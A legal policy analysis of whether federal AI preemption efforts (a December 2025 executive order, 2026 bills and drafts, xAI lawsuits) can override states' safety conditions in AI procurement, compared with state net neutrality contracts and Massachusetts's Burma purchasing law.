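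Agencies can preempt state law through regulations, but only within the authority Congress gave them. The Federal Communications Commission's authority over AI models is doubtful, since its statutes mostly concern communications networks. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* reports that attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia, two of them Republicans, opposed the FCC's preemption efforts. The Federal Trade Commission's task is to write a policy statement, which would explain the agency's view but not bind the states.

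The Federal Trade Commission's theory could still matter to a state buyer if a court accepted it. If a state required a chatbot to refuse to explain how to break into a water utility's network, the developer might argue that the state was making it alter truthful outputs, since the refusal may withhold true information. The argument is weak because an open refusal does not deceive anyone.

### What the exception protects

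Section 8 of the order requires two presidential advisers to draft legislation that would preempt conflicting state AI laws. They may not propose preempting "otherwise lawful" state laws on certain subjects, including child safety and "State government procurement and use of AI."

The procurement exception gives state buyers only limited protection because it restricts only what the advisers may recommend to Congress. The task force can still sue over a purchasing rule, and Commerce can still list one as onerous, because the sections that give them those powers contain no exception for procurement. The order also does not define "State AI laws", so it is unclear whether the term includes a governor's order like Oregon's.

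The exception is also limited by the words "otherwise lawful." It would not cover a company-wide condition that violated the dormant Commerce Clause. The Attorney General could argue that a condition violates the clause without contradicting the order, since the task force may challenge any state AI law that is unlawful "in the Attorney General's judgment." The words may only mean that new AI legislation should not add to the existing limits on state purchasing. Even on that more generous reading, a state would have to defend its condition against every challenge already available.

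### Federal lawsuits

The Justice Department first used the order in court against Colorado, which had banned "algorithmic discrimination" in a 2024 law. Elon Musk's xAI sued over the law on April 9, 2026, and the department moved to join the case about two weeks later. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* called this the administration's first use of litigation to limit states' power over AI.

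The Justice Department argued that Colorado's law violated the Equal Protection Clause because it made companies prevent unintentional differences in outcomes by race and sex, while exempting some discrimination intended to increase diversity. This argument would be weak against a test for cyberattack risks. It could matter more for California's planned vendor certifications because they are supposed to cover harmful bias, and the market participant exception is no defense to an equal protection claim.

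On April 27 a magistrate judge granted a request, joined by Colorado's attorney general, to pause enforcement of the state's AI law. The judge did not decide whether the law was constitutional, although McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux* describes the pause as a federal court blocking it. On May 14 Colorado replaced the law with a narrower one based mainly on notices to consumers. The case, *xAI v. Weiser*, remained open on June 1, according to Gibson (2026). According to the National Law Review, the court's order says xAI must seek a preliminary injunction within 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules or replacement legislation.

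The administration therefore got much of what it wanted without winning a judgment. It also kept using Colorado as an example. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported in July that a new federal proposal named Colorado's law, which the state had already repealed.

In August the department backed xAI again, this time against Minnesota's ban on "nudify" tools, which create fake nude images of real people. A federal judge was then considering whether to suspend the ban (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*).

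xAI's separate case against California is more directly relevant to safety conditions because it concerns compulsory disclosure. California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish information about their training data. A court refused to block the law, and xAI appealed, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. The refusal, though preliminary, is encouraging for a state that wants safety reports from its vendors. All three suits challenge regulation, so none of them tests a state's defense that it is acting as a buyer.

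### The White House framework of March 2026

The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) keeps the exception for purchasing but rewords it. The framework recommends that Congress not preempt "requirements governing a state's own use of AI," whether the state buys the technology or uses it to provide services such as policing and public education.

The new version drops "otherwise lawful," which helps states, but it narrows the exception from procurement in general, as in the December order, to rules on a state's own use of AI. The new wording easily covers testing a chatbot for state employees, but it is harder to apply to a demand for a safety framework covering models the state will never use. The White House also says separately that states should not be allowed to regulate AI development.

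It is less clear whether the exception covers an exclusion rule, which determines the products a state uses but bases that choice on the developer's conduct elsewhere. The framework also says states should not "penalize AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models." If Congress enacted that principle, a state could have trouble excluding a developer on the ground that criminals had misused its chatbot. The state would have a stronger case if the developer itself had hidden an incident from regulators.

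The White House also opposes creating a new federal body to make AI rules. A statute that followed this position might not create the kind of federal enforcement system that led the Supreme Court to strike down Wisconsin's blacklist. A challenge to an exclusion rule would then depend mostly on the wording of the preemption clause.

### The proposals of 2026

The Great American AI Act, the June draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-Calif.) and Lori Trahan (D-Mass.), was the first of these proposals to combine preemption with federal safety duties. It would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, Law360 reported. A safety group quickly objected that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

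The draft Great American AI Act would impose a three-year ban on state laws that target AI development, which Congress could renew (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). The draft exempts laws of "general applicability" and state rules that apply after a model's deployment, but DLA Piper thinks it could still preempt the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought its preemption was so sweeping that the draft would do more harm than good as written.

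In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill based on the draft. It would require outside evaluators to assess developers for catastrophic risk, and would establish standards and licensing for those evaluators. It would also preempt state laws that seek to govern "frontier AI," according to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*.

By mid-September, members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). Senate negotiators were also preparing a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

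Anthropic, a developer that also sells to states, urged Congress in June not to block state AI rules without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, according to Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws without setting federal standards* (2026). On October 16 Politico published a confidential draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. The draft would preempt some state laws on public disclosure, third-party evaluation and incident reporting, but not child-safety or civil-rights laws, as Stanciuc reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Hashim adds that the draft would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

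Safety advocates objected, partly because evaluators could certify themselves. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, then conceded that the preemption wording was "not precise enough," in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Cimino said a revision would make clearer that states keep an important role in setting standards for independent evaluators and in regulating a lab's ability to shut down a model, which are the two main subjects of Oregon's purchasing order. Mowshowitz still found the answer unacceptable, because Anthropic had long said it would accept preemption only in return for a very strong federal standard, and he thought the draft did not provide one.

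None of these proposals had become law by early December. Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November midterms and take control in January 2027, when any bill the current Congress has not passed, including the FRONTIER Act, will lapse and have to be reintroduced. A moratorium on state rules without federal safety duties now has little chance, but Congress could still preempt state rules in exchange for such duties. Cimino said some members have "deep reservations" about passing a law that does not limit regulation at either level of government. A Democratic Congress would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

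### The clauses compared

The table shows how the main wording of each text applies to the three kinds of safety condition. For the bills and drafts, it does not account for the presumption from the Boston Harbor case or any procurement exception that Congress might add.

| Text | State measures it targets or spares | Delivered-product condition | Company-wide condition | Exclusion rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
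| House moratorium, 2025 | Targets laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI | At risk | Probably preempted | At risk |
| December 2025 order | Spares "otherwise lawful" laws on state procurement | Spared | Spared only if lawful already | Spared only if lawful already |
| March 2026 framework | Spares rules on a state's "own use"; targets regulation of AI development | Spared | Probably preempted beyond the models the state uses | Unclear |
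| June 2026 House draft | Targets laws "targeting the development of AI models" | Probably survives if it tests a finished model | At risk, especially rules on training | Depends on the misconduct |
| FRONTIER Act | Targets laws that govern "frontier AI" | At risk | Probably preempted | At risk |
| Anthropic draft, October 2026 | Targets some laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting | At risk if it requires an outside evaluation | At risk on those three subjects | At risk if based on breaches of such laws |

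The June draft and Anthropic's draft could treat the same contract differently. If Oregon required an outside misuse test of an already released chatbot, the June draft would probably allow the requirement, but Anthropic's draft would remove third-party evaluation from state control. Oregon could reduce the risk of preemption by having its own staff test the product, if it can find people with the skills.

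The June draft's exemption for general laws suggests that a state could also require an independent security test of all software that handles sensitive records, whether or not it uses AI. That rule would catch many of the ways an AI agent could leak data. It would be much less useful against biological weapons risks, which ordinary software does not create.

If Congress passed a law like the FRONTIER Act, a state purchasing office could ask for a copy of the federal evaluation of the model being offered. Asking for it would hardly interfere with the federal system.

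### Congress's power over a state's own purchases

A court could avoid the question of Congress's power by reading a vague preemption clause narrowly. In *Gregory v. Ashcroft* (1991), the Supreme Court refused to apply federal age discrimination law to Missouri's retirement rule for judges because Congress had not made its intention to cover judges "unmistakably clear." *Nixon v. Missouri Municipal League* (2004) is closer to purchasing. Congress had preempted state laws that stopped "any entity" from providing telecommunications services, and Missouri had barred its own cities from providing them. The Court held that the clause did not limit a state's control over its own local governments.

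By similar reasoning, a ban on state laws that target AI development would probably not cover a governor's instructions to state agencies about what to buy. Congress could remove most of the doubt by adding words such as "including through procurement." The market participant exception would not help a state then, just as it did not help Wisconsin. Congress can regulate interstate commerce directly, and selling software to a state is commerce.

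*Garcia v. San Antonio Metropolitan Transit Authority* (1985) gives Congress its strongest support for regulating what states buy. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that Congress could make a public transit authority pay the federal minimum wage and overtime. It abandoned an earlier rule protecting states' "traditional governmental functions," and Justice Blackmun wrote for the majority that states must rely mainly on the political process to protect their interests. Congress therefore already regulates what states pay for labor, one of their largest purchases.

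In *Reno v. Condon* (2000), the Court unanimously upheld federal limits on the sale of drivers' personal information by state motor vehicle departments. Congress had regulated the states "as the owners of data bases" and had not ordered them to regulate their citizens. A supporter of federal preemption could likewise describe a federal limit on state AI contracts as regulating states as software customers.

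The difficulty comes from the anticommandeering doctrine, which bars Congress from ordering states how to govern. *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2018) concerned a federal statute that barred states from authorizing sports betting. New Jersey repealed part of its ban, and the sports leagues sued. Justice Samuel Alito wrote for the Court that forbidding a legislature to pass a law is as much a command as requiring it to pass one. The Court held that a valid preemption clause must rest on one of Congress's constitutional powers and must regulate private actors rather than states.

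A clause can meet that test even if it begins with "no State shall." Alito gave the example of the federal law that stops states from regulating airlines' prices and routes, which in effect gives airlines a right to set their own. A ban on state regulation of AI development would likewise give developers a right to train models without state interference.

A federal ban on safety terms in state contracts is harder to describe as giving developers a right, because they have no general right to sell to a state and a private customer could still ask for the same terms. The ban would look like an instruction to states alone. Alito wrote that the anticommandeering doctrine does not apply when Congress "evenhandedly regulates an activity in which both States and private actors engage." The laws in *Garcia* and *Reno* also covered private parties, and the Court in *Reno* expressly left open whether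 such laws must do so.

Congress would therefore be safest if it applied the same limit to every buyer. It is hard to imagine Congress limiting conditions on the delivered product this way, because hospitals and banks also want to test AI systems before connecting them to their records. A rule against company-wide conditions is more plausible. Congress could bar all buyers from enforcing contract terms that control how a developer trains models they are not purchasing. Few private customers would lose anything they now demand, but the rule would remove states' main way of using contracts to influence the whole company.

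Congress could also limit exclusion rules by giving licensed developers a federal right not to lose public contracts over a violation that a federal agency has already punished. That would protect private companies from a second penalty, roughly as the Supreme Court did for Gould without an express preemption clause.

Congress would find it much harder to force a state to buy an untested model. A law that stopped Oregon from requiring a test would still let it buy nothing. To prevent that, Congress would have to order state officials to spend state money on a product they did not trust, which comes close to the commandeering that *Murphy* forbids.

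### Conditions on federal money

Congress can often get by payment what it could not get by command. *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987) shows how far it can go. Congress withheld 5% of federal highway money from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol, and the Supreme Court upheld the condition, which had a clear connection to road safety. Such conditions must meet several limits, and three matter most here:

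- *Clarity.* A state must be able to see what it is agreeing to when it takes the money. The Court held in *Pennhurst State School and Hospital v. Halderman* (1981) that Congress may not surprise states with conditions after they have accepted.
- *Relatedness.* The condition must have some connection to the purpose of the federal program.
- *Coercion.* The state must have a real choice. In *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius* (2012), Congress had threatened states that refused to expand Medicaid with the loss of all their Medicaid money, which was more than 10% of an average state's budget. The Court held that this went too far. South Dakota had risked less than half of one percent of its budget.

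The December order's broadband condition may not satisfy the first two. It applies to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program, or BEAD, a fund of roughly $42 billion. Congress did not mention state AI laws when it created the program in 2021, and states had joined long before Trump signed the order. The condition covers only "non-deployment funds," meaning money for purposes other than building networks. In June 2026, Broadband Breakfast still described the program as facing legal uncertainty.

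Trump tried to connect broadband funding to state AI laws by requiring the Commerce Department to explain how fragmented state laws threaten broadband projects and the AI applications that depend on fast networks. This reasoning has some logic for a law that restricts AI services across a whole state, but almost none for a misuse test of the chatbot in Oregon's government offices, which would not make anyone's internet connection slower or less useful. States would have a weak argument that the funding condition is coercive, because the money at stake is small compared with Medicaid funding.

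The order faces a more basic problem, since the power to attach conditions to federal money belongs to Congress. In 2018 the Ninth Circuit ruled against an earlier Trump order that threatened to withhold grants from cities and counties limiting their cooperation with immigration enforcement, because Congress had not authorized the condition. The 2025 order allows for this objection by applying the broadband restriction only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law" and directing agencies to determine whether they may add similar conditions to other discretionary grants.

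For those other grants, a state that already has a conflicting AI law could stay eligible by agreeing not to enforce the law while receiving the money. Oregon might have to choose between a grant and its review criteria if a federal agency treated the governor's order as an AI law. Oregon could reasonably argue that the condition refers to states "enacting" laws, and that a governor's purchasing instructions are not an enactment.

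A condition written by Congress, like the Senate committee's proposal in 2025, would avoid the problem of authority, and Congress could easily make its terms clear. The condition would be strongest in a program that paid for AI itself. Congress could offer states money to buy AI systems on condition that they add no safety requirements beyond the federal ones, and a court would have little trouble seeing how the condition relates to the grant. A state that wanted stricter terms could turn down the grant and buy the model with its own money.

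## Net neutrality terms in state broadband contracts

In 2018 several states used their broadband contracts to bring back net neutrality rules that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had just repealed, although the FCC had told them not to. The states mostly prevailed because the FCC lacked the power to stop them. No court appears to have decided whether they were acting as buyers rather than regulators.

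Net neutrality is the principle that internet providers should treat all lawful traffic alike. They should not block or slow particular websites and apps, or take payment to carry some traffic faster.

In 2015 the FCC banned blocking, paid priority and "throttling," which means slowing traffic because of its content or source. It also adopted the Internet Conduct Standard, a broader ban on unreasonable interference with what people do online. In December 2017 it voted to repeal all four rules and rely mainly on making providers disclose their practices.

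### What providers had to promise

Montana's governor, Steve Bullock, responded first, on January 22, 2018. His *Executive Order Providing for Internet Neutrality Principles in State Procurement* (Montana Governor's Office, 2018) required any provider that wanted a state contract after July 1 to follow all four repealed rules for "any consumer in the State of Montana." The provider also had to disclose its network practices and terms to all its Montana customers.

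New York followed two days later with *Executive Order No. 175*, which required a "binding agreement" in every new or renewed internet contract from March 1. The order's reach is unclear, because one clause concerns the service that state bodies receive, while another allows contracts only with providers that "adhere to net neutrality principles," presumably for everyone they serve. The order dealt with resellers better than California's N-5-26 does, because it required the same agreement from agents and any other company offering internet service to the state.

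On February 15, 2018, Vermont's governor, Phil Scott, signed *Internet Neutrality in State Procurement* (Vermont Governor's Office, 2018), an order that bans paid priority for "any Internet customer" without saying where the customer has to be. In May the legislature added a statute, Act 169, that requires providers to get a certificate from the Secretary of Administration before selling internet service to the state. To get one, a provider must show that it does not engage in the banned practices "in Vermont." Royle (2022) explained to legislators in *Comparison of Act 169 and E.O. No. 2-18* that this phrase limits the statute to Vermont but extends it to all internet service offered there.

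| Measure | Contracts covered | Customers covered by the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Montana order | State contracts after July 1, 2018 | Every consumer in Montana |
| New York order | New and renewed contracts from March 1, 2018 | State bodies, and probably the provider's other customers |
| Vermont order | Executive branch contracts from February 2018 | All customers, with no stated geographic limit |
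| Vermont Act 169 | Contracts of all three branches from April 15, 2019 | Every customer in Vermont |

Montana's order and Vermont's statute imposed company-wide conditions on broadband providers, but only for service within the state. An AI safety framework could not easily be limited to one state.

The governors of Hawaii, New Jersey and Rhode Island signed similar orders, and Oregon passed a law on state contracts, according to MediaPost's *Vermont Holds Off Enforcing Net Neutrality Law*. Washington and California regulated providers directly.

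### The FCC's attempt to preempt state rules

The FCC had expected states to react, so it claimed in its repeal order to preempt "any state or local measures" that would restore the repealed rules or impose stricter ones. Vermont's Public Service Department warned legislators that their bill would probably be preempted. Governor Scott signed it anyway but told legislators it might need changes to reduce the risk of expensive litigation.

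Five trade associations sued Vermont in October 2018. They argued in the American Cable Association's *Complaint* (2018) that the FCC's order preempted both Vermont measures, and that the measures conflicted with the Communications Act and violated the dormant Commerce Clause.

In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), the D.C. Circuit upheld the repeal but struck down the FCC's blanket ban on state rules. To justify the repeal, the FCC had reclassified broadband from a "telecommunications service," which it can regulate much like a telephone company, to an "information service," over which it has little power. The court held that the FCC could not give up its own power to impose these rules and still forbid states to impose them. It left open whether a particular state rule might conflict with the repeal order.

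The associations pursued that possibility against California, whose 2018 law covers broadband providers whether or not they sell to the state. In January 2022 the Ninth Circuit let California enforce the law, again because the FCC had given up the authority it needed to preempt such laws. The associations dropped the case that May after three consecutive losses, according to Stanford Law School's *ISPs Drop Legal Fight Against California Net Neutrality Law*.

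The Free State Foundation, which supported the providers' position, suggested in *ISPs Drop Case Against California's Net Neutrality Law* (2022) that the Second Circuit, which covers New York and Vermont, might soon disagree. In *New York State Telecommunications Association, Inc. v. James* (2024), the court instead agreed that a federal agency cannot exclude states from an area the agency has no authority to regulate. It upheld a New York law that requires providers to offer cheap broadband to low-income households.

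The day before that ruling, the FCC had voted to reclassify broadband again and restore its net neutrality rules. The Sixth Circuit struck down the new rules on January 2, 2025. Davis Wright Tremaine wrote in *6th Circuit Invalidates FCC's 2024 Network Neutrality Order* (2025) that the decision might end the court battles over the FCC's efforts. But the decision also protects state net neutrality rules, because it leaves the FCC without the authority to displace them.

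### Vermont's stalled lawsuit

Vermont initially wanted to keep enforcing its measures while the courts considered the FCC's order, but it agreed to pause them in March 2019. Under the American Cable Association's *Stipulation Regarding Temporary Stay of Litigation and Injunction* (2019), the state suspended both measures until *Mozilla* was over, and the two sides agreed that the pause had no bearing on the merits. They renewed the agreement in September 2020 and extended it in May 2021 to wait for the Ninth Circuit.

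An April 2022 order allowed Vermont to enforce its statute, but the judge kept the lawsuit on hold until the Second Circuit ruled on New York's broadband law. In Communications Litigation Today's *FCC and 2nd Circuit Decisions Shift Landscape for Vt. Net Neutrality Case* (2024), Barbara van Schewick of Stanford said the Second Circuit's ruling left the industry without "many good choices." By then the Vermont judge had not ruled on any of the associations' claims, and no later ruling on them appears to have been published. The statute remains in force, and Vermont Statutes' *Contracts for internet service* (2025) still requires the legislature's internet providers to certify that they comply.

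Vermont therefore kept its statute but could not enforce it for the first three years it should have applied to contracts. A similar delay would do more damage to an AI safety condition, since a developer may replace its models several times in three years. A state can limit the damage by putting product tests and company-wide promises in separate clauses. If the promises are disputed, the state can then agree to suspend them and keep testing the products it buys.

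### How providers responded

There is no sign that any provider refused to bid because of the new terms, or changed its service to satisfy them. Vermont made this point in court, arguing that the associations had suffered no injury and so could not sue. The associations replied in the American Cable Association's *Plaintiffs' Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss and to Stay* (2019) that a company likely to bid may challenge an unlawful term without first losing a contract. They did not name a member that had turned down state work, which is fairly good evidence that none had, because an example would have strengthened their case.

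AT&T, Verizon and Sprint had contracts with Vermont in January 2019, and the associations said some members had been negotiating new ones since Scott signed his order. By then Vermont had added the net neutrality terms to its bidding and contract templates, but neither side identified a provider that had signed them.

The terms probably changed little because most providers already claimed to follow net neutrality. A spokesman for New England's cable companies told the Associated Press (2018) that the companies followed its principles but wanted one national standard. Bullock and New York's governor, Andrew Cuomo, mentioned the providers' public pledges in their orders. Turning such a pledge into a contract term lets a state enforce it if the company later backs out, but is unlikely to change much immediately.

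The associations objected most strongly to the Internet Conduct Standard, which their members had never promised to follow. They said nobody could tell what it prohibited. Under the federal version, the FCC had spent more than a year investigating plans that exempted certain apps from customers' data limits, and never reached a firm conclusion. Oregon's criteria for "adequate" outside review of AI models could face the same objection. Developers would have less reason to object if the state specified the risks to test, the reviewer's qualifications and the result that would block a purchase.

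### The undecided market participant defense

The states won their main victories without showing that they were acting as ordinary buyers. *Mozilla* concerned the FCC's own authority, and the laws that survived in the Ninth and Second Circuits regulated broadband providers directly. Vermont could have raised the market participant defense, but the case stopped before the judge considered it.

The associations had already prepared an answer based on *Gould* and *Brown*, in which the Supreme Court rejected spending rules from Wisconsin and California. They also cited a 2012 Second Circuit remark that effects outside a contract suggest a government is regulating. Vermont's statute was vulnerable to this argument because it required providers to prove how they treated every customer in the state. Scott had also said publicly that he disagreed with the FCC's repeal and that Vermont could "uphold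 these values" itself, a statement similar to those that could hurt California and Oregon.

Montana had the best reply. Bullock described his order as a response to "state procurement policy and local economic needs," which closely follows the Supreme Court's description in *Gould* of what legitimate purchasing might look like. He also pointed out that Montana has thousands of employees across the state and offers many services only online. If a provider slows a resident's home connection, the resident may be unable to use a state website even when the state's own connection works.

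This does connect the purchase to the provider's other customers, but it justifies less than Montana demanded. It supports requiring a promise not to slow traffic to government websites, but does not explain why the state, as a buyer, should care whether a provider slows a film. Montana's order would probably have failed the *Cardinal Towing* test as too broad, and few private companies ask their internet provider to treat all its other customers in a particular way.

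A promise limited to the state's own connections would have been much safer legally. The Second Circuit's *Sprint Spectrum v. Mills* (2002), which the associations cited, supports such a term. Federal law restricts local regulation of radio emissions, but the court let a school district enforce a limit on them in its lease for antennas on a high school roof because the district was acting as a landlord.

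An AI developer's treatment of other customers usually affects the state less than Montana's example suggests. If the developer gives a private company a poorly protected chatbot, the tax office's chatbot still works. The main exception is the security of a model that all customers share.

### How AI purchasing compares

The FCC lost in *Mozilla* even though it had a statute, a formal rulemaking and an express preemption clause. No comparable statute supports President Trump's December 2025 order on state AI laws. If the FCC adopts the AI disclosure standard described in that order, it will face the same problem it faced in *Mozilla*. The Sixth Circuit's decision has made that problem harder, because the judges interpreted the Communications Act for themselves instead of deferring to the FCC.

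States were able to copy the repealed federal rules almost word for word into their broadband contracts, but there are no repealed federal rules for frontier AI. A state could instead borrow definitions from SB 53, which would also reduce the risk that developers face conflicting terms in different states. The associations similarly feared that each state would define "throttling" differently.

A few large suppliers dominate both the broadband and frontier AI markets. Governments in Montana had about $50 million in contracts with providers such as Verizon, AT&T, Charter and CenturyLink, according to the Benton Institute's *Montana governor's order requires net neutrality for companies seeking state contracts*. That total includes county and local contracts, so the order covered only part of it. The lack of refusals does not show how much influence these contracts gave the state, because compliance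 burdened providers so little. Green building purchases offer better evidence of how public buying affects a wider market.

When there are few suppliers, a state also needs a plan in case they refuse its terms. Vermont's order allows the Secretary of Administration to waive the terms if an agency justifies the request in writing and a waiver would serve a "legitimate and significant interest" of the state. A state buying AI could use a similar waiver when only one model can do an urgent job. The waiver would also help the state in court, since Wisconsin's blacklist failed partly because it was so rigid. But if officials grant waivers routinely, developers will have little reason to accept the condition.

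The states' success with broadband depended on a gap in federal power, which Congress could avoid leaving in an AI statute. The Second Circuit noted that when the FCC has full authority over a telecommunications service and decides not to impose one of the usual duties, states may not impose it either. Congress could write the same rule for AI. If a federal AI agency then decided not to require a kill switch, a state that wanted one in its contracts would have to rely on the market participant defense, which Vermont never tested.

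## Massachusetts's purchasing law on Burma

In 1996 Massachusetts began to penalize companies bidding for state contracts if they did business with Burma, now Myanmar. It defended the law in court with the market participant argument, which Vermont never got to test, and lost. The decision and a later one about Florida and Cuba matter for two AI measures: California's plan to keep buying from companies that the federal government has wrongly called a security risk, and Oregon's ban on AI from certain vendors.

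### The restricted purchase list

The First Circuit's *National Foreign v. Natsios* (1999) describes how state officials kept a "restricted purchase list" of companies doing business with Burma. A company qualified for the list if it or its majority owner had even one lease, franchise or distribution agreement there. By 1998 the list had 346 companies, 44 of them American.

Every bidder had to declare its Burmese business under oath. With a few exceptions, such as medical supplies, a listed company could win a contract only if the item was essential and no one else offered it, or if every rival's bid was more than 10% higher. The sponsor said the bill's "identifiable goal" was free elections in Burma, and the state never claimed that the law would benefit Massachusetts economically.

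The law influenced companies. Massachusetts bought more than $2 billion of goods and services a year, and at least three companies that left Burma cited the law as a reason. This is better evidence of a state's buying power than the net neutrality dispute, where no provider seems to have changed its service. At least nineteen local governments passed similar laws on Burma, while Japan, the European Union and a group of Southeast Asian countries protested.

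Three months after Massachusetts acted, Congress imposed its own sanctions. It cut off most aid and authorized the President to ban new investment by Americans if Burma's government increased its repression. It also told him to work with other countries on a joint strategy, and let him waive the sanctions for national security. President Clinton banned new investment in 1997. American companies could still run their existing operations and buy or sell ordinary goods, both of which Massachusetts penalized.

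### The market participant defense fails

The National Foreign Trade Council, an association of companies that trade abroad, sued over the law in 1998. Judge Sandra Lynch, writing for the First Circuit, which covers Massachusetts, held that the state was acting as a regulator.

Massachusetts compared its law to Boston's workforce rule. Lynch replied that Boston had set terms for projects it was paying for, while Massachusetts was imposing conditions on activities "not even remotely connected" to its dealings with the companies. The state also argued that its law, unlike Alaska's rule for timber buyers, left companies free to act as they liked once their contracts ended. Lynch called this distinction "hollow" because the list let Massachusetts monitor what companies did everywhere, all the time.

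Massachusetts finally compared itself to private companies that had stopped doing business with Burma over human rights. Lynch answered that a state must act as an ordinary buyer would, and that pointing to some buyer who had done the same was not enough. Judge Fletcher later gave more weight to private examples when he cited the cleaner vehicles that FedEx and UPS had bought. A state defending a safety condition would still be wise to show that many customers ask for something similar.

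Lynch also wrote that the exception covers only goals that favor a state's own citizens or secure local benefits. A test that protects residents' tax records easily meets that requirement, but a safety framework meant to prevent disasters anywhere in the world is harder to describe as a local benefit.

Lynch then found two problems specific to foreign affairs. The Constitution gives Congress power over foreign commerce, and she doubted that the market participant exception applies to it at all, because a foreign government has little reason to care whether a state hurt its trade as a buyer or as a regulator. The Third Circuit had disagreed in 1990, when it upheld Pennsylvania's buy-American law.

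The other problem was a 1968 Supreme Court decision that struck down an Oregon inheritance law. Oregon's courts had used the law to judge foreign governments before letting people in those countries inherit. Lynch concluded that a state may not affect foreign relations more than incidentally, even as a buyer. She counted it against the Massachusetts law that it had succeeded in driving companies out of Burma.

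Her objection that Massachusetts was controlling conduct beyond its borders is weaker since the Supreme Court's 2023 decision in National Pork Producers Council v. Ross. She also objected that the condition had nothing to do with the purchase. That objection still holds, and it is the one that matters most for conditions that cover an AI developer's whole company.

### What the Supreme Court decided

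The Clinton administration sided with the companies. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae Supporting Affirmance* described the law as an attempt to "effect political change in Burma" through state contracts. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), all nine justices agreed that the law was invalid, but the Court relied only on the law's conflict with the federal sanctions.

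Justice Souter found three conflicts, as Spiro (2000), in *U.S. Supreme Court Knocks Down State Burma Law*, explains:

- *Discretion.* Congress had let the President decide how hard to press Burma. He could not offer to lift sanctions that Massachusetts controlled.
- *Scope.* The federal ban covered only new investment by Americans. Massachusetts also penalized existing operations and foreign companies.
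- *Diplomacy.* Congress wanted a joint strategy with other countries, and disputes over the state law had distracted from it.

The Court rejected Massachusetts's argument that the state and federal governments both wanted democracy in Burma. "The fact of a common end hardly neutralizes conflicting means," Souter wrote. The Court also rejected the argument that the state was only deciding how to spend its own money, as it had when it struck down Wisconsin's blacklist.

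The Court did not decide whether the law also violated the foreign commerce power or the federal government's general power over foreign affairs, or whether a market participant exception applies to either. It also declined to say how it would have ruled on the state and city boycotts of South Africa in the 1980s. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Foreign Affairs Federalism and Well-Meaning Mischief* (2000) criticized this outcome for leaving states free to keep trying to make foreign policy. Because the Court left these questions open, Lynch's broader rulings bind federal courts in Massachusetts but not those in California or Oregon.

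The order of events is a greater concern for states. Massachusetts passed its law when there were no comparable federal sanctions, and the law became vulnerable three months later when Congress acted. If the United States joined an international agreement on frontier AI, a state condition that had been lawful for years could become invalid in the same way.

### Florida and the port of Mariel

In 2012 Florida barred companies with business in Cuba from state and local contracts worth $1 million or more. The ban also applied if a bidder's parent company or affiliate did business there. Odebrecht, a Florida builder with a Brazilian parent, had never worked in Cuba, but foreign companies in the same group were helping to expand the Cuban port of Mariel. The builder had won almost $4 billion in public contracts in Florida, and in 2011 all its revenue came from public infrastructure and transportation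 projects.

In *Odebrecht Construction, Inc. v. Secretary, Florida Department of Transportation* (2013), the Eleventh Circuit upheld an order blocking Florida's law on Cuba before it took effect. Federal sanctions on Cuba were about fifty years old, far more detailed than those on Burma, and full of exceptions for food, medicine and telecommunications. Florida's law had none of these exceptions. Its penalty for a false declaration was at least $2 million, while the federal civil penalty for illegal trade with Cuba was at most $50,000.

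Florida relied on a 2010 decision in which the Eleventh Circuit had let it stop public universities from spending state money on travel to countries the State Department listed as sponsors of terrorism. The court said the travel law was different because Florida had not picked the countries itself, penalized anyone for traveling, or tried to obstruct trade. A state thus has much more freedom to control how its own institutions spend money than to punish companies for what they do abroad.

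Odebrecht also shows that a contractor can get a condition blocked before losing a contract, because losing the chance to compete is itself an injury. The harm was also irreparable, since states are generally immune from damages claims in federal court. A frontier developer could make both arguments once a state put an unlawful term into a solicitation, although most developers depend much less on state contracts than Odebrecht did.

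### Congress lets states act on Sudan

Several states adopted similar measures over the killings in Darfur, in western Sudan. According to *Senate Report 110-213*, a federal court struck down Illinois's Sudan law in February 2007. Spiro had pointed out after *Crosby* that Congress could in effect reverse that decision by expressly approving state measures on Burma. At the end of 2007, Congress expressly approved state measures on Sudan.

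The *Sudan Accountability and Divestment Act of 2007* let states and cities withdraw their money from companies with certain business in Sudan, such as oil, mining or military equipment. Its definition of "investment" includes contracts for goods or services, so the permission covered purchasing as well as pension funds. Federal law would not preempt measures that met the act's conditions. A state had to notify the Attorney General, use credible public information, and give each company 90 days' notice and a chance to respond. The permission would end after the President certified that Sudan had met a list of commitments.

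President George W. Bush signed the act reluctantly. In his *Statement on Signing the Sudan Accountability and Divestment Act of 2007* (Bush, 2007), he wrote that it "purports to authorize" state divestment and could be read as shielding states from federal oversight. A signing statement does not change a statute, but this one suggests that presidents will resist sharing such decisions with states even when Congress tells them to.

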